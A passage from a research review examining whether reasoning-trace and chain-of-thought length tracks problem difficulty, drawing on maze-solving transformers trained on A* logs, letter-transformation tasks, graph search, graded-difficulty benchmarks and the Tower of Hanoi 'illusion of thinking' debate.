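The check for duplicates may be part of what the model failed to learn. In half a million Wilson mazes, A* never reached a listed cell by a second route, so the model had no training examples of that case. On the open grid in the example, the case arises as soon as A* closes its third cell. If the model lists such cells again, it may keep exploring the same area until it runs out of tokens. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits the differences between generators better than general distance from the training mazes does, because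 the model had far less trouble with the two new generators that made no loops than with the two that did.

The claim that computational complexity is not a significant factor conflicts with the result on Wilson mazes. These mazes all come from one generator, so they differ mainly in how much work A* does to solve them, and trace length correlates with that work (ρ = 0.98). A narrower claim would fit the data: on some kinds of maze, trace length follows the amount of work A* does, but the evidence for this doesn't carry over to other kinds.

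Neither paper measures how far the test mazes are from the training mazes, which the claim about distance requires. Both infer distance from the name of the generator. Only two test sets have their own correlation coefficients, one from the training generator and one from another, so the published figures can't show the correlation declining step by step as mazes become less familiar. They also can't show that traces get longer with distance, as they would if length depended on it.

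Total variation distance, which Zhao and colleagues use in their error bound, would help little here. Wilson mazes never contain loops and practically every Drunkard's Walk or Searchformer-style maze does, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1 for both. It is probably close to 1 for depth-first mazes too, because their long corridors distinguish them from typical Wilson mazes. Yet the model solves more than half of the depth-first mazes and none of the others. A useful measure would need to capture features that affect the search, such as the number of loops or the size of open areas.

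### Loss of correlation coincides with loss of ability

The lengths are hard to interpret mainly because of how often the models found a route. The last column of this table is for Qwen3-8B, a larger model with ordinary pre-training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A*'s log written in English sentences.

| Test mazes | Loops | Wilson-trained model, solved | Searchformer-trained model, solved | Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Wilson mazes, solved |
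|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | No | 79.9% | 40.8% | 100.0% |
| Kruskal | No | 83.2% | 44.6% | 99.9% |
| Depth-first | No | 54.0% | 19.9% | 99.3% |
| Drunkard's Walk | Yes | 0.0% | 62.1% | 53.4% |
| Searchformer-style | Yes | 0.0% | 56.2% | 6.0% |

The Wilson-trained model solved none of the 1,000 Searchformer-style mazes, so the correlation of 0.02 comes entirely from failed attempts. It can't show how the model allocates tokens on unfamiliar mazes it can solve. The open grids have almost the same problem, with 95 failures in 100.

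A network of this size can solve mazes with loops. The Searchformer-trained model solved 62.1% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes although it had never seen one, slightly more than it solved of the kind of maze it was trained on. The Wilson-trained model's failure therefore comes from its training. After reinforcement learning on 10,000 more Wilson mazes, it solved 89.6% of Wilson mazes but still no mazes with loops.

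Over all five test sets, 35.8% of the Wilson-trained model's traces contained a formatting error, such as an unfinished entry. The loop-free mazes produced too few invalid traces to account for all of these, so more than 800 of the 2,000 traces on mazes with loops must have had one. A runaway trace, which stops only at the token limit, will usually break off in the middle of a five-token entry, so runaways may account for many of these errors. The checking program classifies any trace with a formatting error under that category and doesn't examine it further, so it doesn't record earlier errors, including any problems with duplicates.

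However, trace length can still track reference cost when the model fails. The model also failed on 201 of the 1,000 Wilson mazes, and ρ was 0.98 with those included. If all 201 had been runaways spread evenly over the range of difficulty, ρ would have fallen to about 0.64. If they had been runaways on only the hardest mazes, ρ would have stayed high but r would have been well above 0.40. So most of the failed traces on Wilson mazes must have been roughly as long as A*'s logs. The model probably made a mistake in an otherwise ordinary search, or wrote a sound log and then a bad route.

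A model can thus fail in at least two ways. It can make a slip, which leaves the trace's length nearly unchanged, or it can stop following the procedure altogether, after which the length is unrelated to the maze. Changing the generator seems to have replaced the first kind of failure with the second. This is still an effect of distribution shift, and for some purposes the mechanism doesn't matter. For example, someone who has only a trace from an unfamiliar maze can't use its length to judge how hard the maze was.

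The published results are compatible with two accounts of what trace length measures. If traces were long on unfamiliar mazes even when the model solved them correctly, length would reflect unfamiliarity, as Palod and colleagues propose. Length would instead be a sign of breakdown if it were wrong only when the model had lost the procedure. A reader could then treat the length of any trace with a correct route as a fair guide to how much computation the reference algorithm needs, whether or not the maze is familiar.

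Lehnert and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, and sampled 64 attempts at each test puzzle. When the model that imitated A* found a shortest solution, its traces were about as long as A*'s logs. When it found a correct but longer solution, which happened in less than 5% of attempts, its traces were much longer than A*'s. Dividing the attempts by outcome therefore shows that the excess length went with poor performance. Unfamiliarity can't explain it, because the test puzzles came from the same source as the training puzzles.

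### Separating shift from failure

Some of the missing analyses need no new experiments. The most informative would be separate coefficients for Kruskal and depth-first mazes, because the Wilson-trained model was trained on neither and still solves 83.2% of the Kruskal mazes and 54.0% of the depth-first mazes. If ρ is close to 0.98 on both, a change of generator is not enough to remove the correlation. A sharp drop on Kruskal mazes would strongly support Palod and colleagues, since accuracy there is no lower than on Wilson mazes and loss of ability couldn't explain the drop. High trace validity makes the first outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the checking program tests whether each operation is legal, not whether A* would have chosen it next. A valid trace can therefore be longer or shorter than A*'s log.

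Both papers could also report solved mazes, ordinary failures and runaways separately for each generator. Correlation coefficients for solved mazes alone could mislead, because a model may solve mainly the easy mazes of an unfamiliar kind, and the narrower range of reference costs would itself lower the correlation. Comparing solved mazes with similar reference costs across generators would avoid this. The papers could also report the average difference in tokens between the trace and A*'s log, which doesn't depend on the range.

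Two of the models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained are better suited to the question than the Wilson-trained model. After training only on Wilson mazes, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 534 of the 1,000 Drunkard's Walk mazes, which contain loops. Only 33.7% of the traces that led to those correct routes were valid, against 100% on the three loop-free kinds of maze. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar pattern in grade-school mathematics, where nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace until the test problems differed from the training problems. The Drunkard's Walk mazes can therefore be used to test directly whether trace length still follows reference cost when the route is correct but the trace is invalid.

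The other candidate is the Searchformer-trained model after reinforcement learning. It solved 89.1% of mazes of the kind it was trained on, 91.2% of Drunkard's Walk mazes and 68.8% of Kruskal mazes, which is enough of each to compare familiar mazes with unfamiliar ones. But fewer than half of its traces on the first two kinds were valid, down from more than 80% before reinforcement learning. Its trace lengths may also match A*'s less closely than before on familiar mazes, and any comparison would have to use that weaker match as its baseline.

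A new set of test mazes could vary unfamiliarity by degrees. Opening a wall between two corridors of a Wilson maze adds one loop and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers could open one wall, then two, then ten, and select mazes that require about the same amount of work from A* at every stage. The number of loops would then measure distance from the training data separately from A*'s work and the model's accuracy. If traces on solved mazes grow longer as loops are added, unfamiliarity itself affects length. If traces stay as long as A*'s logs until the model stops finding routes, the correlation disappears on Searchformer-style mazes because the model fails to solve them.

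## Other models trained from scratch: how training data shape test length

### Mazes that need more or less search than in training

A new generator changes many features of a maze at once. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran a test that used only mazes from Wilson's algorithm and varied only the amount of search. They trained a new model with the same architecture on 50,000 mazes whose A* logs ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, with 10,000 mazes in each 500-token band. The test set included mazes with logs shorter and longer than that range.

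| Length of A*'s log (tokens) | Test mazes | Solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500, as in training | 1,000 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 500 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of A* without its mechanism. A longer trace gives even a model that has learned the right procedure more chances to make an error, but a constant error rate would explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. If the familiar mazes average 2,250 tokens, the middle of their range, an accuracy of 67.8% implies that 500 more tokens should lower accuracy from 35% to about 32%. It fell to 16.2%, so errors must become much more frequent once the search goes beyond the training range.

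The model solved a slightly higher share of mazes with logs under 1,000 tokens than of mazes within the training range, even though these shorter logs were also outside that range. Unfamiliarity may still have lowered accuracy on these mazes, because accuracy within the range probably rises as the search gets shorter, and the published figure is an average over the whole range.

The paper doesn't report trace lengths for this test, but its validity figures give some evidence about them, since a runaway trace is never valid. The model wrote a valid trace and a correct route on about 680 of the 1,000 easiest mazes, even though A*'s logs for those mazes were shorter than any training trace. It did the same on 42 of the 500 hardest, where the trace was probably longer than any in training. A valid trace can search in a different order from A*, so the model's traces may differ in length from A*'s.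 Still, the model doesn't seem to have lengthened or shortened its traces to fit the training range. This also makes it less likely that the runaway traces on open grids arose simply because the correct traces were short.

### Traces that belong to other mazes

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the A* logs of the 500,000 Wilson training mazes, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze, followed by its own correct route. The model trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on matching traces and 10.0% for a model trained on routes alone. With 1,000 test mazes and a single training run each, the 3.4-point gap between swapped and matching traces is too small to show that swapping helps. The gap was much larger when models were trained and tested on Searchformer-style mazes,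 where the swapped model solved 89.1% and the matching model 56.2%. A second pair of runs gave 86.8% and 64.9%. None of the swapped models' traces was valid for the maze in the prompt.

Because the shuffle was random, the length of a training trace was unrelated to the maze it was paired with. A model that fitted these data perfectly would write long traces as often on easy mazes as on hard ones, and its trace lengths would have about zero correlation with A*'s. This is an inference from the training data, since the paper reports no trace lengths for the swapped models. If it is correct, a model can solve five out of six mazes even when the length of its trace is unrelated to their difficulty.

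The error counts fit this inference. Over all five kinds of test maze, 10.1% of the swapped Wilson model's traces had a formatting error, against 35.8% for the model trained on matching traces. Even if all the swapped model's errors fell on the 2,000 mazes with loops, about three-quarters of its traces there had none. Since runaway traces usually contain such an error, most of the swapped model's traces probably ended normally, although it solved only 11.7% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes and 0.2% of the Searchformer-style ones. The model was never carrying out a search that an unfamiliar maze could disrupt, so the lengths of its traces would be stable under distribution shift but uninformative even without the shift.

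It is less clear why irrelevant traces help. The model may use the extra runs through its layers to work on the route, whatever tokens it writes. But Amiri and colleagues found that dots were a poor substitute for informative tokens in parity problems, so extra runs are not always enough. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. As they increased the proportion of swapped traces in a set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion approached 100%.

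Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes didn't restore the link either. Afterward, the swapped Wilson model solved 99.5% of Wilson mazes, but none of its traces was valid.

### Training on a single length

Zhao and colleagues trained models on problems that were all the same length, and the models stuck to that length. The problems apply simple operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. If a problem applies F1 and then F2 to APPL, the chain of thought is the intermediate string NCCY followed by a reminder that F2 is still to come, and the answer is CCYN.

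In one experiment, all the training strings had four letters. The trained model got every new four-letter string right and every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that models add or remove letters to reach the training length. In one of their examples, the model had to apply F1 and then F2 to IGLLQ. The correct intermediate string is VTYYD and the correct answer is TYYDV, but the model wrote TYY and then gave the four-letter answer TYYV.

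Their edit distances are stronger evidence than the examples. An edit distance counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The last column below gives the distance for a four-letter answer whose only error is having too many or too few letters.

| Letters in the test string | Average distance from the correct answer | Distance if the answer has four letters and no other fault |
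|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

The match is so close that nearly all the answers must have had four letters. The intermediate strings fit less well. For strings of three, five and six letters, their distances are clearly higher than a length error alone would produce, so they must contain other mistakes too. The evidence for a fixed length is therefore stronger for the answers than for the chains of thought.

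In another example, a model trained only to apply F1 twice had to apply it once to AABD, which gives NNOQ. It wrote NOAZNNOQ as its working and answered AABD. The right answer appears at the end of the working, but the model then applied F1 again and returned to the original string. It reproduced the number of steps from training but not the number of tokens, since its working was eight letters long, twice as long as in training. Zhao and colleagues instead describe this as padding the chain to its training length.

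The training data make these failures less surprising. If every training string has four letters, "transform each letter" and "write four letters" fit the examples equally well. No single length fits maze logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and the model trained on them coped with shorter searches. When Zhao and colleagues compared training formats, filling the unused space after each example with blanks didn't help with new lengths, but packing examples together and cutting them into blocks did. They attribute the improvement to the wider range of lengths the model then saw.

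They also propose a formula for the error rate at length L after training at length L₀:

ε(L) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀)·[1 − exp(−(L − L₀)²/2σ²)].

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the training length, and σ sets how quickly errors increase away from it. They assume this formula rather than derive it. It treats problems shorter and longer than the training length alike, which fits the letter strings fairly well. It would not fit the mazes, where only the longer searches caused a sharp drop.

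### The same graphs with shorter or longer traces

In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) changed the length of the training traces without changing the problems. Each problem is a graph whose nodes lie in layers. Every edge runs from one layer to the next and has a weight from 1 to 5. The model has to find the path with the lowest total weight from the single start node to the single end node. The researchers trained transformers with 28.5 million parameters from scratch on traces that list partial paths and their total weights.

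Some models learned from traces that work through the graph layer by layer, the most efficient order, and average 33 steps. Others learned from traces that follow each path to the end before backing up. These average 58 steps, because finding a better route to a node means redoing the paths beyond it.

One of the paper's example graphs has 16 edges. The model trained on efficient traces wrote 16 steps, one for each edge, and the model trained on backtracking traces wrote 24. The second model first reached node 5 through node 2, at a distance of 4. It later found a path through node 3 with a distance of 2, so it had to recalculate the paths beyond node 5. The same thing happened at node 4. If it had tried node 3 first, it would have needed only 16 steps.

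The length of an efficient trace equals the number of edges, so it depends only on the graph. The length of a backtracking trace also depends on the order in which the model tries the nodes, so it will usually correlate less with the size of the graph, even if the model follows the procedure perfectly.

With the same budget of 128 million training tokens, the model trained on backtracking traces was nevertheless more accurate than the one trained on efficient traces, even though longer traces left room for fewer graphs. Length alone doesn't explain the advantage. Traces that explored in random order averaged 43 steps and gave the worst results of the three, and writing every efficient step twice slightly reduced accuracy. Alberghi and colleagues suggest that backtracking traces are easier to learn because each step usually extends the one before, which makes the next token more predictable.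 A developer who chooses training traces for accuracy could therefore end up with a model whose trace length is a worse guide to the problem's difficulty.

Test length can also differ from training length on familiar kinds of graph. In one variant, the training traces skipped steps at random and returned to them later, averaging 65 steps. When the trained model always chose the most probable next token, its traces averaged 231 steps and 18% of its answers were right. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the average fell to 74 steps and accuracy rose to 81%. Alberghi and colleagues attribute the difference to loops in which the model repeats itself. The weights and the kind of graph were the same in both cases, so comparisons of length need to hold the sampling method fixed. Similar loops may contribute to the runaway traces on unfamiliar mazes. Researchers could check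 this by varying the sampling method there.

### What carries over to longer problems

The drop in accuracy on longer searches also occurs in models that write no chain of thought. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write the shortest path between two points on a grid map directly, as a list of moves. On maps not used in shortest-path training, the models succeeded on more than 90% of paths when the paths were no longer than those in training. Success fell to 77.4% on longer paths of 21 to 30 moves and 53.0% on those of 31 to 40.

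They then cut each long path into two pieces, each short enough to fall within the training range. When the model could solve both pieces separately, it solved the whole path 81.1% of the time in the 21-to-30 group and 58.9% in the 31-to-40 group. Unfamiliar positions late in the sequence probably didn't cause the failures, because the models had earlier trained on random walks much longer than these paths. The models seem to struggle to keep applying the rule over more moves.

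Adding paths of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little even at 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 moves made performance worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor picking the shortest of ten attempts removed the decline with length. The path lengths a model can handle can therefore depend on rare training examples, which outsiders would struggle to find in a large model's data.

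Whether a trace helps with longer problems depends on the task. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. On families of statements with a lot of variety and fairly short proofs, models that wrote a proof first usually did better than models that answered at once. On families with less variety or very long proofs, answering at once was better, by as much as 50 percentage points. The models that wrote proofs misjudged fewer statements, but they often failed to stop on the families with long proofs. Runaway traces therefore occur in pretrained models as well as in small models trained from scratch.

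The same researchers trained one-layer transformers from scratch on a simpler task, in which symbols form separate branches such as A→B→C→D and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. The model was trained on pairs that are close together and tested on pairs further apart. Its trace lists every other symbol in the second symbol's branch, so it writes A, B, C to check whether A leads to D, and A, C, D to check whether A leads to B. The trace is therefore equally long for near and distant pairs. Models trained with this trace generalised to distant pairs much better than models whose trace stopped on finding the first symbol. The task was unusually easy in one respect, because the wrong pairs always came from different branches and the model only had to check whether the first symbol was on the list. Even so, the result shows that a model can solve larger problems without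 writing a longer trace.

### From small models to large ones

In these experiments, researchers know everything the model trained on and can change one feature at a time. When Alberghi and colleagues got traces of different lengths for the same graph, they could therefore attribute the difference to the training traces. With a commercial model, the same difference could come from many parts of its training. The swapped traces also show that a model can be highly accurate even when its trace has nothing to do with the problem, so accuracy alone can't establish that length tracks difficulty. These experiments don't measure how often large models behave like this.

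The results for pretrained models are mixed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on two-step letter problems. Both then solved all the two-step problems, none of the one-step problems and almost none of the three-step problems. Pretraining evidently doesn't stop narrow fine-tuning from limiting a model to problems with the number of steps it was trained on. But each model went through about three million training examples, so we can infer little from this about how it would have behaved without them, or about reasoning models trained on chains of many different lengths.

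The benefit of swapped traces did not carry over to the larger model that Valmeekam and colleagues tested. They compared the Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on matching traces with versions fine-tuned on routes alone and on swapped traces, with these percentages of test mazes solved:

| Test mazes | Routes alone | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
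| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues say that these results are largely consistent with those from the small models, and stress that fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But fine-tuning on routes alone improved it about as much or more, so the swapped traces added no notable benefit. Matching traces did better than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes in pretraining, which muddies the comparison, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the content of a trace matters as little in large models as it seems to in small ones.

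Most of the models in this section also learned to imitate traces that a program had written in a fixed format. A reasoning model, by contrast, develops much of its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in ordinary language, where the same step can take five words or fifty. Results from the small models suggest the hypothesis that a reasoning model writes about as much on a new problem as it learned to write on similar-looking ones, even if the new problem needs far less work. To test this, researchers need problems whose difficulty they can change while keeping their appearance nearly the same.

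## Reasoning models on puzzles of graded difficulty

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, LoRe-Mono, consists of problems of this kind. It has 40 seed questions, ten each in mathematics, science, language and code. Version N of each question repeats an operation N times, with N running from 1 to 30. In one language question, the model walks N steps through a grid of letters whose rows and columns shift after every move. In one code question, it works out what a short Python loop returns after N rounds. In the examples the paper prints, the number of steps is the only part of the prompt that sets the difficulty.

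### More repetitions, longer chains

Zhang and colleagues gave the questions to ten open reasoning models with 1.5 to 80 billion parameters. Each model made eight attempts at every version, with a cap of 20,480 tokens. For each N, they averaged the chain lengths over the questions and then calculated Spearman's ρ between N and the average. Five of the ten models show the range of results:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All 40 questions |
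|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.861 | 0.910 | −0.346 | 0.151 | 0.875 |
| Thinkless 1.5B | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.648 | 0.794 | 0.976 |
| AdaptThink 7B | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Sky-T1 32B | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.711 | 0.874 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.794 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

Nine models scored at least 0.967 overall. This result is the best evidence that length tracks difficulty in reasoning models, and it counts against the hypothesis that they write roughly the same amount for problems that look alike.

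The exception is the smallest DeepSeek model, whose chains of thought did not get longer as N increased on code questions and tended to get shorter on language questions. On some code questions its chain was empty. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the model ended its chain immediately and then worked through the program in its answer, which their length count excludes. Working done in the answer may therefore explain part of the weak correlation on code.

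The high coefficients describe averages, which are much smoother than the lengths for a single question. Someone who has one chain for one question can't expect anything like ρ = 0.99. Suppose length rises evenly with N on every question, plus a random error with the same standard deviation as the trend. The correlation would then be about 0.7 for one question and about 0.99 for the average of 40. Averaging can also hide whole groups of questions that don't follow the trend. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 0.875 overall even though its lengths failed to rise in two of the four subjects. Before averaging, Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the lengths for each question to run from 0 to 1, so a question on which the chain grew by 50 tokens counts as much as one on which it grew by 10,000.

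The other limit is that difficulty here means the number of repetitions of one operation. The prompt states that number, so a model that writes one line per repetition will produce longer chains for harder problems without estimating their difficulty. None of the printed examples requires the model to search for a method, as a maze or a competition problem does.

Some questions may not get harder as the design intends. In one science question, an enzyme turns one unit of substrate into product at each tick if it has a cofactor token to use up, and a new token arrives every k ticks. The question asks how much product there is after n ticks. If the process starts with A₀ units of substrate and C₀ tokens, the answer is the smallest of A₀, n and C₀ + ⌊(n − 1)/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. A solver who finds this formula needs only a few operations whether n is 3 or 30. If the models'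 chains grew on this question as they did on science questions in general, their length tracked the number of steps described in the question rather than the smaller number needed to solve it.

Failed attempts could also contribute to the correlation, because the averages include wrong answers and accuracy fell as N rose. If more attempts at the later versions ran on to the cap, the average length would rise even without any useful extra work. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Next's accuracy in mathematics was only loosely related to N (ρ = −0.403), while its lengths followed N almost perfectly.

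LoRe-Mono can't show whether the later versions are also further from the training data. The questions are new, but a task with 30 updates is probably rarer in training than one with three, so N may measure both difficulty and unfamiliarity. A version of the enzyme question could help separate the two. Once the substrate has run out, further ticks change nothing, so adding them makes the question more unusual but no harder for a solver who notices. If the chains of thought kept growing past that point, something other than the required computation would have to be the cause.

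### Two questions in one prompt

A high rank correlation doesn't establish that length is proportional to difficulty, as the compute law requires. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting two unrelated questions in one prompt. They took 500 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, MATH500, and paired each with one from a different subject, such as algebra with geometry. For the resulting 250 pairs, they calculated

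error = Σ|C(x₁₂) − C(x₁) − C(x₂)| / Σ[C(x₁) + C(x₂)],

where C is the average length over eight attempts and x₁₂ is the prompt that contains both questions. The error is 0 if every pair gets exactly the sum of what its two questions get alone. It would be 0.5 if every pair got half the sum.

The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, so the typical gap was a third to a half of the expected length. In one example, the smallest DeepSeek model wrote an average of 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about the remainder of a polynomial. It answered both correctly every time. When given the two questions together, it wrote 732 tokens, about an eighth of the sum, and answered correctly in a quarter of its attempts.

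Random variation accounts for some of the measured error but leaves most of it unexplained. If repeated attempts at a question vary in length by half their average, a perfectly additive model would still score about 0.14 with eight attempts and two questions of equal length. The formula also ignores the direction of each gap, so the score doesn't indicate whether a model wrote too little or too much on a typical pair.

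Pairing also changes how familiar the prompt is. MATH500 is public, and single competition-style questions are common in training data, while two unrelated ones in a row are probably much less common. The models may have failed at additivity because the format was unusual. Pairing a question with a trivial one, such as 2 + 2, would show how much the format alone changes the length, since it adds almost no difficulty.

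### Number of steps and number of states

A problem can be harder because it takes more steps or because the solver has to distinguish more possibilities. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, compared the two using ten tasks that a finite automaton can solve, such as following a pointer around a circular list or tracking footballers who swap positions. They varied the run length, which is the number of moves the automaton makes, and the number of states it needs. Five swaps among three players have a longer run than two swaps among eight players, but need fewer states.

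They measured length differently from Zhang and colleagues. They sorted each model's attempts by length, calculated the accuracy at each length, and recorded the length at which accuracy peaked. Across eleven models, this length had an average Pearson correlation of about 0.8 with run length and 0.23 with the number of states.

The correlation with states varied widely between models. It was −0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model. Without the distilled model, the average rises to 0.34. The correlation with run length varied less, from 0.60 to 0.96.

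The theory of chains of thought gives a reason to expect the weak correlation with the number of states, which Lee and colleagues find somewhat surprising. An automaton makes one move for each input symbol, however many states it has, so a chain that records the state after each move has the same number of entries with 3 states as with 300. With more states, the solver must know more to make each move correctly. That can make a problem harder without making its ideal chain longer, so a model that uses tokens well may write equally long chains for an easy problem and a hard one.

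A model's usual chain-of-thought length is not necessarily the best one, and Lee and colleagues used the difference to improve accuracy. They predicted the best length for held-out combinations of run length and states, sampled several attempts, and kept only those close to the predicted length. Accuracy rose for all but one of the 15 models they tested this way, by up to 3.8 percentage points.

The held-out combinations show that the relation carries over to new settings of a task, but they don't show whether it carries over to new tasks. The study also can't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of prompt length. Each pointer move adds a line to the prompt, so the best chain-of-thought length might partly depend on the amount of text to process. Lee and colleagues also chose settings that were difficult but mostly solvable, and left out models that did little better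 than guessing on a task, so their results don't cover the point at which a model stops being able to solve the problem.

### Puzzles where length rises and then falls

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately went past that point, increasing the size of each puzzle until accuracy was close to zero. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, they used Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row, and Blocks World, in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged. They tested five versions of reasoning models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

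Chains at first got longer as the puzzles got larger. They got shorter again near the size at which a model began to fail almost every time, although most were far below the length limit. The decline was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. A chain of a given length could therefore come from a moderately hard puzzle or from one far beyond the model's ability.

On the easiest puzzles too, chain length only loosely tracked the work required. In one chain, Claude found the three-move solution to the two-disk puzzle almost immediately, then repeated it six more times, partly because of a suspected typo in the prompt. In their wider analysis, Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles Claude often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

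They interpret the decline in length near failure as a limit on how the models' reasoning scales. Critics have mostly challenged the fall in accuracy, but some of their objections also apply to length.

#### Output limits and accumulated errors

The models had to list every move, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate eight tokens per move, which makes 13 disks impossible within 64,000 tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, uses ten tokens and reaches a similar limit. But the models failed well before that limit. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, long before the model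 could run out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 on up to eight disks with 30,000 tokens, also reports that token limits were not the main constraint.

Khan and colleagues argue more convincingly that errors accumulate. A single wrong move fails the whole solution, so even a small, constant error rate makes accuracy fall steeply as solutions get longer. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If every move was equally likely to be right, that implies about 99.3% accuracy per move, which would give 81% accuracy on whole puzzles with five disks and 3% with nine. The apparent collapse could therefore happen without a sudden change in the model. However, Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which fits this explanation less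 well.

The models never reached their token limit, so the limit does not explain why their chains of thought became shorter. A steady accumulation of errors does not explain the decline either, because it would not shorten the chains.

#### Deciding not to write the answer out

Lawsen proposes that the models stopped because they judged the full answer too long. He cites outputs from another user's replication in which a model writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop there to save space. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the same idea, that the model gives up early because it anticipates that it can't finish within the limit. If so, chains on large towers are short because the full answer is long. The instructions make this more plausible, because they told the models to write out the complete list of moves for any solution they explored in their chains.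 A model that followed this instruction would write longer chains for larger towers just by copying out moves, and one that stopped following it would write much shorter ones.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take about 330,000. He ran too few trials for a precise success rate. The same program works for any number of disks, so writing it doesn't test whether a model can carry out the moves. But the result shows that the number of tokens can depend strongly on the form of the answer, even for the same puzzle.

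Lawsen's comment needs some caution as a source because Claude Opus wrote most of it and, according to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. His explanation also can't account for all the results. Shojaee and colleagues saw the rise and fall in most of their combinations of puzzle and model, but only the Tower of Hanoi has answers whose length grows exponentially. A River Crossing puzzle with three pairs takes 11 moves, which no model would need to abbreviate.

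#### Puzzles that changed with size

Two other objections concern the tasks the models were given. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so a model may have been right to stop early on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now restrict the analysis to fewer than six pairs and note that most models already failed at three. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote long chains about solvable crossings and sometimes concluded that they were impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four.

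The Blocks World prompt originally asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest sequence is much harder than finding any valid one, so following the instruction may have made a model's output longer. The prompt printed in the revised paper omits that requirement.

These corrections don't settle what caused the decline, because larger puzzles simultaneously need more moves, require longer answers and are probably rarer in training data. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that training data matter more than computational complexity, but they can't confirm this because they had no independent measure of how often each puzzle appeared in training. Nearly all the shorter chains also come from puzzle sizes at which the model failed. Failure often accompanied runaway traces in the maze experiments but short chains here, so it can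 distort chain length in either direction.

### Logic puzzles where length keeps rising

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found no such decline on average. They tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle from a popular collection by Simon Tatham. Each kind had four levels of difficulty, set by the size of the grid and the number of clues, with five puzzles at each level. The table gives the percentage solved and the average number of tokens, including the answer:

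| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0.0%, 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0.0%, 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,601 | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |

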